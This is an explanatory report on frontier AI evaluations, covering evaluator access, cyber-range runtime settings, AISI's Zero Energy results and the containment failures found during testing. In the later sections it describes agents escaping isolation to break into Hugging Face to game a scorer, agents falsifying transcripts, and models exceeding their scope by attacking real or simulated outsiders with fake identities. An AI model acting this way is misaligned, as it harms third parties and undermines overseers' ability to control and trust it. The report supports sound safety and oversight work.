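Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from OpenAI's High threshold and they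 didn't expect a little more training to get it there.

OpenAI compared the result with o3, which it had rated below High in both domains. If gpt-oss did worse than o3 even after this training, it was probably below High too. For biology, OpenAI also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that attackers could already download.

The training improved the biology scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down, and did worse than o3 on the rest of OpenAI's biology tests. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

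In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so the training could not improve its scores by removing refusals. Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Many of its failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, including managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

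OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but didn't significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. The evidence mostly supports that conclusion, but gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models on a test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols, even before the extra training.

The comparison with those models probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI didn't give them the same training. But the study may underestimate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The training data was limited, the tools were basic, and OpenAI didn't restore the hazardous material it had filtered out of the model's original training data. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provided some outside evidence on biology.

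Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could take open-weight models to High or Critical without any single release looking like a big step. The specific results were soon out of date. In mid-2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity, and about a year later OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

An outside group could repeat the gpt-oss study on a closed model only if the developer let it retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues divide evaluator access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

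| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests before release, read the model's reasoning, switch filters on and off, and use earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version | System prompt, available tools, broad training topics, details of safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own results | At least 20 working days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
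| AL2 | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, and see the probabilities it gives to possible words and how the filters respond | How the developer ran its tests and how it configures the released product | At least 20 working days | A more reliable estimate of the model's greatest ability and of how well the safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings, retrain it in any way, and test the filters separately | A detailed breakdown of the training data, plus full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Probably the most accurate estimate available, and whether the developer's own claims hold up |

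Helpful-only models belong to the lowest level, so an evaluator who has only the public product doesn't even reach AL1.

AL1 can show that a model is dangerous, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. The evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, and whether a request reveals an ability depends heavily on its wording. At AL2, retraining may bring out abilities that requests alone didn't reveal. The evaluator can also see the probability the model gave the correct answer, such as 10%, instead of estimating it by asking the same question many times.

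AL3 might help evaluators detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) by letting them look for signs of it inside the model. The evidence comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried this kind of access on a closed model, so AL3's advantage is still partly a prediction.

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, and evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators got one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, build suitable software around the model or repeat runs that failed. Deeper access makes up for some of the lost time, because evaluators who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer runs to get useful statistics. But retraining the model and inspecting its internals also take time.

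Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think developers could already provide AL2 without much security risk.

### Why developers limit access

Some limits on evaluators' access protect the public. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, and criminals could use leaked notes on how to defeat a safety filter. Other limits protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see a model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. People who evaluate several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers also need staff to supervise the work, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

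Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show this information to outside evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

That doesn't remove the conflict, because evaluators often need commercially sensitive information. Details of the training data, for example, help them predict what a model may have learned. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this conflict had led to disputes and redactions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

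Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that doesn't expose the model's parameters. Developers can also use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. These measures protect fairly well against theft and leaks, but they do less to counter a company's interest in avoiding embarrassing findings, which is why publication rights matter so much.

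### The dispute over British access to Mythos 5.1

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill looked less dependable on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and didn't give it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards, which made it especially important to test. OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test Astra before releasing it that month.

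Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The article also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

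Some British officials suspect that this request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but this is unconfirmed, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The US government had already intervened in June, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after the authorities discovered a jailbreak.

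The American argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is risky to share before they are fixed. But AISI was asking to test the model, and its findings could have helped both governments decide what to fix. The American request also affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Britain couldn't rely on one company if the other withdrew.

The Trump administration soon reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list all the models, so it's unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He also acknowledged that a country relying on other people's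 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

By December, AISI had tested both Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had carried out original security research of a kind AISI hadn't seen before.

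The White House's request would have given American government testers access first, though Mint doesn't specify whether CAISI or another agency would do the testing. The deeper access that Charnock and colleagues describe for CAISI dates from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several versions of their safety filters, along with information about how the filters worked and where they were weak.

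### Outside evaluators inside the companies

METR's access grew considerably during 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

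In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators much deeper access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to outside assessment.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

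Most evaluators will get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which are separate from Charnock and colleagues' levels. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. Unlike AL1 to AL3, these tiers cover publication rights. An evaluator could have complete access to a model and plenty of time, but the public would learn little if the developer could block the report.

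OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the work of the four assessors:

- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.
- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
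- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as a six-week pilot at OpenAI's offices.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

OpenAI says that assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Critics argue that this falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes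 the programme, but concludes that it doesn't provide the employee-level access Altman pledged.

OpenAI's four assessments mostly concern how models tend to behave and how well the company can notice bad behaviour. None is mainly a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. SecureBio's work at Anthropic is closer to dangerous-capability evaluation, since it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. But SecureBio has Anthropic's lowest tier of access, so it needs the company's approval to publish its findings.

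## Setting the runtime: tools, budget, attempts and defences

A model's score also depends on its runtime, which includes its tools, its budget, the number of attempts it gets and the defences it faces. Testers measure capability by looking for the settings that bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. To estimate risk, they also have to ask whether a real attacker would have those settings. Attackers can often match or exceed a tester's budget, but they can't control whether their victims have a security team.

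### Scaffold, tools and internet access

A language model only produces text, so it can't attack a network until a scaffold passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. On long jobs, the scaffold also has to manage what the model remembers. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. That is far more than fits in a model's context window. If the scaffold discards an important finding, the model may spend hours rediscovering it, which will lower its score for a reason that has little to do with hacking ability.

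A better scaffold raises the score. Attackers have an advantage because they can start with free software and improve it for months, while an outside evaluator may have only a few weeks. Giving the test to a second team is a useful check. If that team can quickly raise the score by rewriting the instructions or the software, the first result partly reflected the first team's engineering.

The US Department of Energy has built Stormbreaker, an evaluation system for operators of critical infrastructure. Testers can use it to vary a model's instructions, tools or environment separately and measure the effect of each. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, which is more informative than a test that the model always passes.

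Tools raise scores in the same way. For Zero Energy, AISI gave the models a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard security-testing tools. Anyone can download it, so the choice was realistic. A state intelligence agency would also have private tools and know of undisclosed software flaws, so a model working for it might do better than it did in the test.

Internet access usually helps as well, because the model can read documentation and download software. But it can also inflate a score if the solution is online. AISI used to allow internet access in some cyber tests to give models what an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI tightened its controls after agents in a few runs acted against real people and organisations. Keeping the internet off for Zero Energy made the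 test safer but left the models with fewer resources than almost any real attacker would have.

### Time and computing budget

Agents spend much of their budget on approaches that don't work, so a model with more time and tokens will usually get further. AISI's finding that performance rises log-linearly with computing power can be written as

score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

where *b* is the gain from each doubling of the budget. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million is about 3.3 doublings, which raises the score by about 3.3*b*. The next gain of that size would require a billion tokens. The relationship can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%.

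Testers therefore have to compare models at the same budget. In its April 2026 tests, AISI set a budget of 100 million tokens for Claude Mythos Preview but had results for two much older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million. A fair comparison with them has to stop at 10 million.

Some tests use much tighter limits. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate of how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, about 3% of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median Zero Energy run. At the same price per token, that would cost about $6. A tight limit makes it affordable to run many short tasks, but the results are a poor guide to what someone could do with a few hundred dollars and a weekend.

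Time limits can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded. This would have looked like a large gain in capability, even though much of the difference was in speed.

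Most attackers could have afforded the runs in either case. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, which wouldn't buy much of a professional security tester's time.

### Number of attempts

A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous to anyone it can attack repeatedly. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

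1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With a 2% chance per attempt, a model has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, about an even chance in 35, and an 87% chance in 100. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, which many criminal groups could afford.

This is why testers may report two different numbers for the same model. On one set of long simulated attacks, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, but succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. The average is more relevant to an attacker who will get only one chance, and the number of scenarios solved at least once to an attacker who can keep trying, though that number depends on how many attempts the tester allowed.

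The formula can badly overstate the benefit of repetition when attempts aren't independent. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of success against half of its possible targets and no chance against the rest. Its average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target, its chance of success is about 49%, because repetition doesn't help against targets it can't break into. If it always succeeds against 2% of targets and always fails against the others, the 99 extra attempts add nothing. For a given average, variation between targets always makes the true chance of success lower than the one the formula gives.

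A failed attack may also alert defenders, who may fix the weakness or block the attacker before the next try. But an attacker who reads the logs from a failed run and corrects the mistake can do better than the formula predicts.

Repeated attempts also help much less if the attacker can't recognise success. Someone who has broken into a computer generally knows it. A novice who gets 50 different laboratory procedures from a model, one of which is correct, may have to spend weeks testing each. At the same 2% success rate, repeated attempts are therefore a much bigger concern in cybersecurity than in biology.

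Extra runs also make the tester's estimate more precise. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is stable, so testers can spend their budget on the most informative runs.

### Human help and the starting position

OpenAI found in its gpt-oss study that even a small hint can rescue a run. A stuck model may only need to be told that it is looking in the wrong place. Whether testers should give hints depends on the threat. Unaided runs are the right test when the model might act alone, or when its user is a novice who wouldn't know what to suggest. A skilled criminal would watch the model work and correct it, so unaided runs understate what that person could do with it.

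The starting position can matter even more. A model that starts inside a company's network skips the work of getting past the outer defences, which is a large part of the job. AISI explained in July 2026 that attacks on its cyber ranges begin when the attacker first gains access to the network. Testers often start the model inside for good reason, since real attackers buy stolen passwords and trick or bribe employees. In an exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI assumed that the attacker already had a researcher's access to one machine. The result then applies only to attackers who have got that far, and the test does not estimate how many attackers would.

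Starting a run too early in an attack can hide a model's ability at later stages. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Testers who want to measure a late stage of an attack may have to start some runs there.

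### Whether anyone fights back

Most cyber ranges are much easier to attack than a well-defended company. According to AISI, its ranges as of July had no active defenders or defensive software, and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. A real attacker who set off many alerts might lose access within minutes, but this depends on the victim, since many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at night.

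There is little good public evidence on how far a live defence lowers these scores. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics sells security products and is promoting its own system, and the range is so wide that it shows little except that the configuration matters. Applying those numbers to Zero Energy would be a mistake.

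In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but it scored 52% against Sol's 51% on short evasion tasks. If this pattern holds more generally, tests without defenders measure the abilities that have improved most but not evasion, which has hardly improved. However, the evasion result comes from a single set of small tasks, and a model may not need to evade defenders if it can finish before they react.

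Testers sometimes switch off passive protections too. In one test, Irregular disabled a browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, and Astra found a new flaw and used it to run its own code. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox, but the test was still worth running because someone could combine such a flaw with the one Astra found.

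### Zero Energy

Zero Energy combines most of these settings. Its fictional company does commercially sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. Besides the automated protection software, its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security. To succeed, a model had to obtain a reusable credential for the research section's administrator account. AISI gave the models that objective and no further guidance.

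The protections and the lack of a planned route made this range harder than AISI's earlier ones. The NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete path to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model.

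| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs; an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth early | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The "five hours" in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

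Because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, testers can compare them by time and cost but not by success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. These are large gains for a model released about two and a half months later, and they would matter to anyone planning to attack many networks.

AISI was struck by the models' original research, in which they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A poor choice of runtime could have hidden this ability, because a model can't do much experimental research in 2.5 million tokens.

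### The mistake in the starting position

AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. The configuration error in the range's router let them skip that stage. Mathur reports that AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". Diario TI reports that AISI's review of the range had missed the error.

The runs are therefore strong evidence that both models can take over the research section of a hardened simulated network once they can reach its internal systems. They don't show that either model could have got in from outside. Both quite possibly could, given Astra's record of finding new flaws in current software, but AISI hasn't tested that on this range.

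The result is still useful despite the error. Access to an internal service is far from control of the network, and the models had to get from one to the other without a password or a planted weakness. Sol presumably had the same faulty router and failed every time, which suggests that the error alone didn't make the test easy. Real companies also misconfigure their routers, and an attacker who came across a similar error would be in much the same position as the models.

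For the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. The difference between the two success rates would show how much protection the outer defences provide. AISI couldn't measure that this time because it hadn't noticed the error.

### How much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones

Earlier in the year, AISI had used a range called The Last Ones to track progress. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The range's designers built in a 32-step route to the goal. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

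That first version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, getting past the obstacle that had stopped the first version.

Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences in completion rate over a long chain of steps. If a model had one chance at each of 32 equally difficult steps, it would need to get about 96% of them right to finish 3 runs in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 in 10. A small improvement at each step can therefore double a model's completion rate, which is why a range can go from impossible to routine within a few months. These figures aren't estimates of Mythos's reliability, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents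 can retry them.

The lack of a planted route matters as much as the stronger defences. The Last Ones was certain to be solvable because its designers had planted the necessary weaknesses, but AISI had no such assurance about Zero Energy. Success on Zero Energy is therefore more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret. Testers can't count how many steps of a planned route the model completed, so it is much harder to say how close Sol came.

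The contrast supports AISI's claim of rapid progress since April but doesn't establish a precise rate. The 30% success rate on one range and 100% on the other aren't directly comparable, because the ranges differ in their goals, defences and starting conditions, and the router error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended.

### A floor on capability, and a poor guide to danger

Several settings limited the models, which is another reason to treat the Zero Energy results as a lower bound on their capability. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The models also had no internet access. They already succeeded every time, so improvements would appear as faster and cheaper runs, or as success on a harder range.

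Other settings made the job easier than a real attack on a similar network.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, budget and no human help | A skilled attacker could improve on all of these |
| No internet access | Harder for the model |
| Cyber safeguards disabled | Easier than using the public product |
| Start with access to internal services | Easier, unless the attacker already has such access |
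| No security team or incident response | Easier than attacking a well-defended company |
| A Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it worked badly on the simulated machines | Easier, and perhaps important, because the goal was to obtain a credential |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Easier than attacking a fully updated network |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Could be easier or harder |

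The last condition is difficult to judge. Most companies rely on cloud services that Zero Energy didn't include, so the models faced fewer kinds of defence. But real networks contain forgotten machines and careless users, which give attackers more openings. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

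"Floor" is therefore accurate only for the task the models did, where a better scaffold or a bigger budget could make them more capable. The result doesn't set a minimum for how well they would do from outside the network or against defenders who respond, because AISI tested neither. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, which seems fair if the network counts as a hardened target.

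The time the models needed could matter a great deal against live defenders. In the test, a 15-hour run only cost slightly more than a shorter one, but in a real company it would give the security team 15 hours to notice the attack. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if the defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could easily finish between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

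## Keeping the test from causing harm

The settings that best reveal a model's hacking ability also make the test dangerous to other people. A tester switches off the filters that would normally stop the model from hacking, tells it to break into a target, and leaves it running for hours. If the model can also reach the internet, little besides its training keeps it on that target. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it has to guard against severe cyber harm from the model's unauthorised actions as well as from malicious users, both during development and before deployment.

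A written biology test is easier to contain than a cyber test with tools, because the dangerous product is text and testers can restrict who sees it. In the cyber test, the model's commands take effect as soon as it issues them.

Cutting the internet connection removes much of the danger, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers download tools, look things up and deceive people. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked outsiders. CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce real networks, laboratories or crises, and that after these containment failures they shouldn't try to.

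### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the evaluation lacked the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of actions that the company uses in its products. OpenAI also monitors many of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but not in this evaluation.

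OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But they could all use an internal service for installing software, which had a limited internet connection. The agents used this service as a message board and as a route to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. Some of those that found the board refused to join in.

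The choice of tasks contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in the way the task required. The agents had already worked out the expected answers but wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so hiding the answers better might not have prevented the attack.

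OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the software service in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face.

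Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, over unusual activity involving credentials on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the claim is based on August's monitoring, after OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Its July monitoring might have done worse.

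In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and scaffold. The stripped-down setup OpenAI had used to measure capability therefore also made the model much more likely to attack the wrong target.

OpenAI paused some training and redesigned its networks so that one compromised service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

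Outsiders haven't confirmed that these changes work. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at 7–13 July and didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts. Testers therefore need a record of the agents' actions that the agents can't alter.

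### Two tests connected to the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, nearly all of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

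| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43, or about 21%, is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, because an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

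In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warning that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

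AISI's instructions were also partly to blame. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, since some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

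AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. This makes it harder to predict how the models would behave outside a test, but the effect on the maintainer was the same either way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent testing group disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

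Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's cyber evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet. AISI had weighed the risk of internet access, even if its judgement was out of date, but testers can't weigh the risk of a connection they didn't intend. Such a connection can make even an obedient model dangerous, because a model told that it's in a closed range and should attack what it finds there may treat a real company's computer as a legitimate target.

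### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

AISI then looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where no live system was at risk. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with its cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

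According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the test environment had no internet access, and AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra itself then proposed the attack. In the successful attacks, it used fake identities to persuade a simulated reviewer to approve the malicious code.

These percentages measure propensity as well as capability, because a model has to attempt the attack before it can complete one:

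share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × success rate among attempts

Astra's 29.2% could mean that it tried in about 30% of runs and almost always succeeded, or tried in about 60% and succeeded half the time. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it never tried or always failed. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the two older models, so greater skill is unlikely to fully explain its higher rate.

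Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets even when AISI's instructions limited the test to a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who uses automatic replies to keep a long run going may therefore unintentionally authorise an attack.

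AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that notices it is in a simulation might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. But the percentages shouldn't be used to predict how often customers would see these attacks, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them.

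### What AISI changed

After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, it announced that it had made all three with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work.

AISI's testers now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas cyber ranges previously had it by default. AISI also planned finer network controls for its ranges, like those it already used in its other evaluations, and live monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions. When designing a test, its staff are now supposed to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to check that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

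AISI describes this as the first phase of the work, and it resumed most but not all of its evaluations. It warns that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Its September test drew on what earlier models had done wrong, and AISI says finding new kinds of failure is still an "urgent and open technical question".

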